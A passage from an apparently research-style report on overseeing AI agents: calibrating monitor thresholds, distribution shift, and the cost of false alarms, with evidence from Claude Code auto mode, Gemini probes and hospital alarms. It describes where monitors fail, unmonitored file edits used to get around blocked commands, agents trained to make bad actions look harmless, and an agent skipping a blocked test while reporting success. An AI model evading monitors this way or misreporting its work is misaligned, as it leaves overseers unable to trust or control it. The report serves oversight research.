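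Approval for one action shouldn't lower oversight of others. In Codex, a user who overrules a denial permits one retry of that exact action, and Auto-review still checks the retry. Kaptein and colleagues' example of an approval policy is looser and requires only that some approval appear earlier in the run. Taken literally, permission to send one harmless email would satisfy the policy for every later email. According to *auto mode*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation, approving a single prompted action after the denial limit returns the session to auto mode. The total denial count carries over, but a single approval is a weak reason to end closer oversight if the user approves most prompts.

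## How calibration fails when conditions change

A threshold tuned on last month's labelled actions is right only if this month's actions resemble them. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an overseer used to tune a trigger and the cases the trigger scores in use. Such shifts are common because developers update agents, because agents get new tools and users, and because the record a monitor reads grows during a long task. The trigger usually keeps producing scores without any warning of the shift, and the overseer keeps comparing them with the old threshold.

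### Four kinds of change

Signals learned from examples lose the most reliability when new kinds of input appear, such as when a company's coding agents start managing cloud servers as well. A probe was not trained on the activations these inputs produce, and a detector of unusual behaviour may flag nearly everything. A safety margin remains reliable if the monitor can still measure it, because $200 left under a spending cap means the same thing whatever the agent is buying.

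The base rate changes when the same kinds of action go wrong more or less often, perhaps because more people have begun sending the agents hostile emails. The monitor still ranks bad actions above harmless ones as well as before. But any signal the overseer reads as a probability, including the predicted probability of breaking a constraint, is now wrong.

When the rules change, so do the actions that need review. If a company decides on Tuesday that every export of customer data needs approval, a command that reviewers passed on Monday now needs a check. The refund scenario from Jing and colleagues is another example. A language-model monitor can adapt if the overseer puts the new policy in its prompt. A probe or a fitted curve will keep reproducing the old verdicts, and a safety margin will measure the distance to an outdated limit.

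The agent can also change. After an update, its activations may no longer mean what they did when the probe was trained, and its stated confidence needs recalibrating. Training an agent against the monitor is worse. If developers reward the agent for low suspicion scores, it can lower them by behaving better or by making bad actions look harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into a small version of this problem when they used an automated search to write prompts that would get past safeguards. Some early runs settled on extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

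These changes leave different traces:

| What changed | In the unlabelled logs | In fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of input | New commands, tools or lengths | Errors concentrate in the new cases |
| Base rate | More or fewer high scores, from familiar actions | Every score band is off in the same direction, while the miss rate and false positive rate stay the same |
| Meaning of "needs review" | Nothing | Reviewers give the same action a different verdict than before |
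| The agent | Scores or habits jump on the release date | Bad actions turn up among the low scores |

### When ten times as many cases need review

If only the base rate has changed, we can calculate the effect exactly. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The odds that an action with a given score needs review are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the frequency of that score among actions that need review divided by its frequency among the rest.

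Suppose a calibrated monitor scores a state at 1.25% when 0.5% of cases need review. The state's odds of needing review are 0.0125/0.9875 = 0.01266 and the base-rate odds are 0.005/0.995 = 0.00503, so the likelihood ratio is 0.01266/0.00503 ≈ 2.52. If the base rate rises to 5%, the base-rate odds become 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. The likelihood ratio is still 2.52, so the state's odds become 2.52 × 0.0526 = 0.1326. Its probability of needing review is now 0.1326/1.1326 ≈ 11.7%, but the monitor still scores it at 1.25%.

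The earlier example assigned a loss of 100 to unchecked harm, 9 to an override, and 1 to a question, which still leaves 20% of the harm. Asking had the lowest expected loss when the risk of harm was between 1.25% and 40%. An overseer who treats this state as a 1.25% risk has no reason to prefer asking to allowing the action. At the true risk of 11.7%, the expected loss is 11.7 for allowing the action and 3.3 for asking.

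The same mistake happens at the upper cut-off. A state scored 20% now has a true probability of about 72%, so the expected loss is 15.5 from asking and 9 from overriding. To respond correctly, the overseer would have to start asking at a score of 0.12% and overriding at 6%. With the old cut-offs, it lets the agent proceed in every state scored between 0.12% and 1.25%, when it should ask, and it asks in every state scored between 6% and 40%, when it should override.

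The total cost shows how much this matters. Suppose that the labelled week of 10,000 actions had contained 500 harmful ones instead of 50, with the same spread of suspicion scores among the harmful actions and among the harmless ones:

| | Old thresholds (ask from 0.4, override from 0.8) | Corrected thresholds (ask from 0.2, override from 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 100 | 40 |
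| Middle responses | 602 | 1,884 |
| Overrides | 237 | 442 |
| Total cost | about 16,300 | about 12,500 |

Under the old thresholds, 1.1% of the actions let through are harmful, ten times the 0.11% in the original week. A statistical guarantee that the rate stays below 0.2% would have failed without any fault in the monitor.

### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

In practice, a change in workload rarely changes only the base rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts in which an agent could easily affect the wrong thing. The prompts cover four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. They vary in how direct the wording is, how many items match the description and how much harm a mistake could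 do. Each prompt has a fixed list of items the agent may act on.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model judged each one against the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The results were:

| | All actions | Seen by the classifier | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, blocked | 27 | 27 | 0 |
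| Unsafe, allowed | 115 | 64 | 51 |
| Safe, blocked | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Safe, allowed | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

The 93 unchecked actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from monitoring, so no threshold could have caught them. In these tests, some of those files held the state of the system. The list of cluster jobs was in a file called jobs.json, so removing a line from it had the same effect as cancelling a job. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the file instead.

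The classifier's drop in accuracy raised the overall miss rate more than the unchecked file edits did, and the two problems need different repairs. If the classifier had also reviewed the file edits, and had missed unsafe ones at the same rate as other unsafe actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81.0% to 70.3%. If it had instead missed just 17% of the unsafe actions it reviewed, as in Anthropic's own test, the overall rate would have been about 47%.

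The classifier lost almost all of its ability to distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. Among the actions it saw, it blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones. The agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflates the count of false positives. The high base rate of unsafe actions (56% of all actions) can't explain the loss of accuracy, because neither the miss rate nor the false positive rate depends on the base rate.

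Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier judges how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. It often missed commands that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. The miss rate was 94.4% when the prompt named one item and 77.6% when it used the broadest description, although part of that difference comes from the mix of jobs. In high-impact environments the classifier blocked more commands of every kind, so the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier would need ownership information to do better, but auto mode is designed to withhold the tool results that contain it.

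Ji and colleagues don't think their 81.0% contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic counted accidental overreach in its employees' ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side. Its tasks are also synthetic, with imitation commands that the agent sometimes couldn't find, so the share of actions that went through file edits may be much lower in ordinary projects. The test does show that an error rate measured on one workload can be badly wrong for another.

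Auto mode has also changed since the tests, which describe its behaviour in April 2026. Anthropic now tells the classifier whether a project has unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them, and the classifier checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo's findings led to changes of this kind. Those attacks weren't ambiguous clean-up requests, so it is unclear how auto mode would now perform on AmPermBench. The exemption for file edits was still in place when Wu and colleagues tested version 2.1.288.

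Making auto mode the default may have changed the mix of requests its classifier reviews. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. The classifier now reviews work for people who never chose auto mode, and their requests may differ from the employee traffic Anthropic used to measure the classifier's false alarms.

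### Probes on longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues measured how well monitors perform on new kinds of input. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and set every threshold using short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request placed before, after or among the files.

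| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses a weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that adds up its highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses its highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

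Averaging fails because the harmful part is so small. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to score highly. If one harmless token in a million scored highly by accident, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt a 59% chance. The probe that averages over ten neighbouring tokens works better because a whole sentence about an attack is enough to trigger it, but one stray token seldom is.

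The averaging probe's failure would have been hard to notice from its alarms. It flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts and only 0.5% of long harmless ones, so an overseer who tracked only false alarms would have thought the probe had improved.

Other shifts caused smaller losses, and no monitor did best on all of them. When an attack emerged gradually over a conversation, the ten-token probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When a language model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Using a language model as the monitor doesn't guarantee robustness, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

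Training on long prompts also reduced the weighted-average probe's misses on long attacks, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. A cheaper option was to send Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases in which the ten-token probe was least certain. This gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. It depends on difficult cases getting uncertain scores, because the second monitor never receives a long prompt that the probe is confident is harmless.

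The study covers prompts in a single domain, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could stop a run partway through. But the length problem probably carries over to agents, because an agent's record can grow from a few hundred tokens to hundreds of thousands within one session. A monitor that reads the whole record could be well calibrated early in a session and miss nearly everything later on.

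### A selector that transfers between models

Some signals survive a change of agent. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, built a selector, a small model that decides whether to accept another model's answers to questions about images. The answering model zooms in on the parts of the image that it relies on and returns those crops with its answer. The selector then gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crops. The final confidence is

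0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × location + 0.1 × fit.

SIEVES trained its selector only on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and applied it unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five unfamiliar benchmarks. It compared this selector with an otherwise identical one trained to predict correctness alone. On one benchmark of fine visual detail, with o3 answering and a 5% limit on errors, the SIEVES selector could accept 23.1% of answers and the simpler one almost none. At the strict error limits used in the main comparison, the SIEVES selector accepted more answers in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

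The likely reason is that the selector checks evidence, such as whether a crop contains the traffic light, instead of how confident the answering model sounds. Rodriguez and Rohrbach think selectors that read only text learn to rely on this cue, which varies from model to model.

However, those results show only that the selector's ranking transfers, because the measure uses the best threshold for each benchmark, and finding that threshold requires knowing the right answers. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to o3's answers on the five benchmarks. Each correct answer earned 1 point, each wrong one lost 2, and each refusal scored 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the simpler selector.

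According to the paper, o3 was right 82% of the time on HR-Bench, so accepting every answer without a selector would have scored 82 − 2 × 18 = 46 points, far more than the 17.9 that SIEVES scored. On VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people, o3 was right 46.9% of the time, and accepting everything would have scored −59.3 instead of 6.3. The threshold was much too strict for the easy benchmark and very useful on the hard one. A change in the base rate of errors would produce this pattern, and correcting for it might have recovered many of the lost points.

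Coverage also stays low when the limit on errors is strict. SIEVES could accept only 8% of o3's answers on HR-Bench under a 1% limit. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest, but haven't built, a similar selector for coding agents. It would check evidence such as a failing test, the relevant code and the same test passing after the change. The idea fits the earlier results for Caper, which also relies on observed evidence.

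### Correcting a threshold with old and new labels

If only the base rate has changed, the overseer can keep the old labels and correct the odds. This requires an estimate of the new base rate, which the unlabelled scores can provide. In the labelled week, a threshold of 0.4 flagged 80% of harmful actions and 4.6% of harmless ones. Suppose 8.4% of all actions now score 0.4 or more. If the new base rate is π, then

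0.084 = 0.8π + 0.046(1 − π),

which gives π ≈ 5%.

The calculation assumes that the monitor still flags 4.6% of harmless actions. The overseer would see the same 8.4% of actions flagged if the base rate had stayed at 0.5% and a new tool had raised the false positive rate to 8%. A higher base rate calls for a lower threshold, while a higher false positive rate calls for a higher threshold or a better monitor. Labelling a random sample of 200 recent actions would usually show which change had occurred, because the sample would contain about ten harmful actions if the base rate had risen and about one if it had not. At two minutes per action, the labelling would take less than seven hours. If the sample confirms the new base rate, only the midpoint of the fitted curve needs to change, from a score of 0.9 to about 0.66.

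When the kinds of input change, the overseer can reweight the old labels to match current traffic. If shell commands made up 20% of the labelled actions and now make up 60% of all actions, each labelled shell command gets a weight of 3 and every other labelled action gets a weight of 0.5. This works poorly when the mix has changed a lot. If a type of action has grown from 1% to 50% of traffic, 100 labels in a set of 10,000 carry half of the total weight, and the set is only about as informative as 400 evenly weighted labels. (The effective number of labels is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each label's weight.) Reweighting can't help with a type of input that the old set doesn't contain, such as a million-token prompt when all the labelled prompts are short.

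When the rules change, old verdicts become wrong, and the overseer can't fix them by changing their weights. Reviewers can still reuse the old actions by judging them again under the new rules, starting with the kinds of action the change affects.

Recalibrating on recent labels corrects for any of these changes if the sample includes actions the trigger allowed. Labels from escalated actions alone show false alarms but not misses. Recalibration also can't improve a monitor's ability to tell cases apart. It would have helped SIEVES on HR-Bench, where the ranking was good and the threshold was wrong, but it would have done little for auto mode on AmPermBench, where auto mode was as likely to block a safe action as an unsafe one.

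Until new labels arrive, a detector can send inputs unlike the calibration set to closer review. The detector can be as simple as a length limit. If no calibration prompt was longer than 10,000 tokens, a rule that sends every longer prompt to a second monitor would have covered all of the long attacks in the Gemini study, but it would also have sent every long harmless prompt. Such a detector doesn't help when familiar actions change their meaning or become more dangerous. For example, a command to delete one named branch looks the same whether the branch belongs to the user or to a colleague.

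### Adjusting caution after each outcome

Another remedy skips the diagnosis and adjusts the trigger according to what happens. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method of this kind called Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, scores every option. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the fallback. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

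U − λΔ,

where λ is the current level of caution. After seeing the outcome, it updates

λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of violations, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a step without one lowers it by 0.015. Each increase takes 19 such steps to reverse, so λ holds steady when one step in 20 causes a violation, which is the target rate.

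Suppose a thorough code change has utility 1, the fallback has utility 0.3, and the penalty is 2. The system chooses the thorough change as long as 1 − 2λ is greater than 0.3, which means λ is below 0.35. If λ is 0.2 and a violation occurs, λ jumps to 0.485, and the system uses the fallback in similar cases for about the next nine clean steps.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T steps, the average loss is exactly α + (λ(now) − λ(start))/(ηT). At some level λ̄, the system always chooses the fallback. The fallback does no harm by assumption, so from there λ can only fall, and it never rises above λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

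α + ((λ̄ − λ(start))/η + 1)/T.

If λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, there can be at most 11 violations beyond the target rate, however long the run. This bound holds under any distribution shift because it requires no assumption about which cases arrive. But the overseers must score every risky action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they all give a harmful action the same score as doing nothing, the method cannot stop that action at any level of caution.

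The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one. The minimal patch was the fallback. The researchers secretly told the agent to plant a security flaw in about half of the thorough patches. Ten overseers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

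| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers seem to have added little. Choosing the thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also give 5% flawed patches, and it would solve about 13.5% of issues. The method solved 14.3%, which is two or three more issues out of 300. A system can compensate for a weak signal by using the fallback more often, so meeting a target doesn't prove that the signal is good.

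In a text game with moral choices, violations occurred in 10.9% of steps with a 10% target and 6.2% with a 5% target, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Each run had only 100 steps, so the extra violations that the bound allows had little time to average out. In the most relevant test for distribution shift, the chance of a planted flaw rose from 20% to 80% partway through the software issues. The method stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote among the overseers went well above its target.

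The method depends on observing the losses. Random labelling errors average out over time, and a delay of up to 50 steps in learning the outcomes adds at most 50 violations to the total. But if reviewers consistently notice only one violation in five, the method holds the noticed rate at 5% and lets the true rate reach about 25%. An overseer who examines only escalated actions would record unseen harm as success, which would make the system less cautious.

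Long periods without violations pose a similar risk. Under the basic rule, 1,000 clean steps would lower λ by 15, and it would take more than 50 violations in a row to reverse that. While λ is below zero, the system favours the actions that overseers flag. In the software experiment, Overman and Bayati prevented this by keeping λ at or above zero, and overseers who use the method should probably do the same.

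The method needs a safe fallback, so it can't be used for robots and other agents that can't always pause safely. It also learns only from failures, so it does nothing to prevent the first one. With a target of one violation in 10,000 steps, λ barely moves until a violation occurs, and the bound in the example would still allow 11 violations beyond the target. That is tolerable when an agent drafts replies that a customer can correct, but not when it could delete a company's only copy of its records. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend using it alongside monitoring of each action for such risks.

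## What false alarms cost

When a monitor checks every action for a rare harm, the share of its alarms that are false grows as the harm gets rarer. Each false alarm takes a reviewer's time, delays harmless work, and may lead the agent to abandon a good action. If false alarms are frequent enough, people may stop reading the alarms or switch the monitor off.

### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real (the precision) depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the base rate π:

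precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to the running example of 10,000 actions a week, using the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's fast filter and its full pipeline. As before, the borrowed rates are only an illustration. The last two columns assume a person spends two minutes on each alarm.

| Trigger | Actions that need review | Alarms | Real alarms | Precision | Review time | Review time per real alarm |
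|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline (d = 83%, f = 0.4%) | 50 | 81 | 41 | 51% | 2.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Fast filter (d = 93.4%, f = 8.5%) | 50 | 892 | 47 | 5% | 30 hours | 38 minutes |
| Full pipeline | 5 | 44 | 4 | 9% | 1.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Fast filter | 5 | 854 | 5 | 0.5% | 28 hours | 6 hours |

When only five actions need review, both monitors have the same error rates as before, but the agents make a tenth as many serious mistakes. The full pipeline therefore raises about ten false alarms for each real one, up from about one. To bring its precision back to 50%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.04%. As agents improve, an overseer should expect a larger share of alarms to be false, even if nobody changes the monitor.

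### Reviewer time, delay and abandoned work

If there are 50 actions to find, the fast filter makes about five extra catches, and each one takes more than five hours of review. That may be worthwhile if a missed action would destroy a database, but not if it would misplace a file.

Two minutes per alarm is optimistic for some kinds of work. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents vet new clients. A reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. At 20 minutes per alarm, 892 alarms a week would take 297 hours to review, enough work for more than seven full-time reviewers.

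Delay grows faster than the workload. If alarms arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from alarm to verdict as s/(1 − ρ), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of working hours that reviews fill. For one reviewer with 892 alarms in a 40-hour week, two-minute reviews give ρ = 0.74 and an average of about 8 minutes. If each review takes 30 seconds longer, ρ rises to 0.93 and the average to about 35 minutes, and nearly all the agents waiting would have done nothing wrong.

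The harm from abandoned work is harder to measure. If a monitor wrongly blocks a test, the agent may skip the test and report that the job is done. The log shows one denial, and nobody sees any bug that the test would have found.

### Whether people keep paying attention

A review is useful only if the reviewer is willing to say no. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex.

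These rates are weak evidence of inattention because the two kinds of request differ. Most commands are probably routine and safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, while a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence, because each of the 1,053 testers saw one command they should have refused. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

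Fatigue can explain only a small part of why testers missed dangerous commands, even if it caused the whole drop in detection from 17% to 5%. Testers missed about 83% of these commands even early in a session, so showing them fewer prompts might have raised their detection rate only to 17%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

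The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The setting was artificial. The head-to-head comparison included only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also found a difference in ordinary use. It had a model grade the harm in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

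Reviewers would probably check an alarm more carefully if half of the earlier ones had been real than if only one in 20 had been. Precision may therefore affect both reviewers' workload and how carefully they check each alarm.

### How users avoid the prompts

Users can also write rules that approve commands in advance. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules, so the share of users with such a broad rule could be from about a quarter to about half.

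Some users go further and turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues describe similar habits among OpenAI's staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another session with the "yolo" option, which turns off both the approvals and the sandbox.

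These figures show how common workarounds are, but not why users chose them. Some users may run agents on disposable machines where a mistake does little harm. Still, an overseer comparing thresholds should account for how much work each one would lead users to do without the safeguard. The share of bad actions caught is the detection rate multiplied by the share of work the safeguard covers, assuming bad actions are equally common in the work it doesn't cover. The fast filter detects 93.4% of bad actions and the full pipeline detects 83%. If the filter's extra alarms led users to switch it off for more than 11% of their work, it would catch fewer bad actions than the pipeline would if it covered all of their work.

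### Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospital staff have worked with frequent false alarms for decades. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning they call for an intervention within a set time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time.

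It is less clear that false alarms make nurses ignore real ones. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a study in which Christopher Bonafide and colleagues analysed video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, a precision of 0.4%. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, and it didn't depend on the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

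The nurses seem to have judged alarms by what they knew about the patient. They responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a potentially fatal heart rhythm. When one of the patient's earlier alarms had required an intervention, they responded in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. Earlier hospital studies had found slower responses after more false alarms, but a heavier workload may have caused some of that slowing.

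The result doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. If these nurses had already learned to respond slowly after years of nearly worthless alarms, a few more or fewer in the past two hours might make no difference. To find that long-term effect, researchers would have to compare them with nurses who rarely hear a false alarm.

A larger study found that staff were somewhat slower to confirm alarms when there were more of them, mostly for less serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. However, they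 couldn't tell which alarms were false, and confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. These cases show that alarm fatigue can lead to deaths, but not how often it does.

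### Evidence from drug warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates of 56.3% to 95.6% for interaction alerts. The share of those overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

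Overriding an alert can be a sensible decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers in US primary care accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

An override may not mean that the doctor disagreed with the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. In 60% of the overrides, the stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended. Some may have picked that reason just to clear the screen, but others were probably following the advice. An approval rate for agent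 actions is similarly ambiguous until someone checks a sample of the decisions.

### Evidence from air traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come too close. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 of these alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at US facilities. They estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of the altitude warnings were nuisance alerts, which are correct according to the system's rules but give the controller no useful information.

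In a study of centres handling aircraft between airports, controllers didn't respond to 62% of the conflict alerts, and none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts make people ignore true ones. Of 495 conflict alerts, 45% were false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded more slowly.

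That may not hold when almost every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false.

Controllers can also recognise a false alert from what they already know, because they watch the same aircraft on radar and often resolve a conflict before the alert sounds. A nurse likewise knows something about the patient. Many overseers of agents lack such knowledge. For example, a user who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work may have only the command to go on. False alarms could therefore be more damaging for agent oversight than for air traffic control, although no study here compares the two directly.

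*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and misses tend to reduce reliance. Raising the alarm threshold may therefore make users take each alarm more seriously, but it also means they should check more of the agent's work when there is no alarm.

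Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend making alerts more noticeable in more urgent situations. The Swedish results are consistent with this, since staff still responded quickly to severe alarms despite the noise from the others. An agent's doubtful but reversible edit could go into a daily report, and only an action that can't wait would interrupt someone.

### Spending a fixed amount of review time

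When review time is limited, false alarms can keep reviewers from reaching real ones. A reviewer with ten hours a week can check 300 alarms at two minutes each. That covers all 81 alarms from the full pipeline, about 41 of which are real. The fast filter is more sensitive but raises 892 alarms, and a reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would see only about 16 real ones. The reviewer would therefore find fewer bad actions with the fast filter, unless its alarms were sorted so that real ones tended to come first.

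The obvious order is from most to least likely to be bad. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviews on errors that the reviewer can't fix. They rank each answer from a language model by

review value = r × c × h / q,

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is how much harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review.

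They tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. The reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Even a perfect ranking would have left 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unchecked. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unchecked, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so the two methods found almost the same number of errors.

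The two rankings differed in which errors they found. Ranking by risk selected about 43 wrong answers that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by review value selected about 102. As a result, 88.1% of wrong answers remained uncorrected after review with the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

The review-value ranking corrected more errors but left more of the serious ones unchecked, which were often harder to fix. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the share left unchecked was 54.9% with the risk ranking and 66.8% with the review-value ranking. They set the values of c and h by hand, and when they raised the estimates behind c by 0.2, the advantage in corrected errors disappeared. No people took part in the test, which used preset rules to judge whether the evidence could correct an error and, if it could, counted the error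 as corrected.

An overseer of agents would need to define c differently, as the chance that the reviewer recognises the problem in time, because a reviewer can stop a harmful action without knowing what the agent should have done. Suppose the reviewer has time to check only one of two actions, which would do equal harm if they went wrong. A file deletion has a 60% chance of being harmful, but the reviewer can't see who owns the files and would spot a problem only one time in ten. An email has a 30% chance of going to the wrong person, and the reviewer would notice nine times in ten. Checking the deletion prevents 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the possible harm on average, and checking the email prevents 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The reviewer should check the email, and the system should hold the deletion until the files' owner responds.

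### When mild responses add up to a large loss

Anthropic argues that false alarms in auto mode hardly matter because the response to each one is mild, typically a single retry. This argument is convincing when false alarms are rare and the agent can recover on its own. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its denials. If an agent recovered from half of its false alarms, the full pipeline's 40 a week would lead to about 20 interruptions, and the fast filter's 846 would lead to 423.

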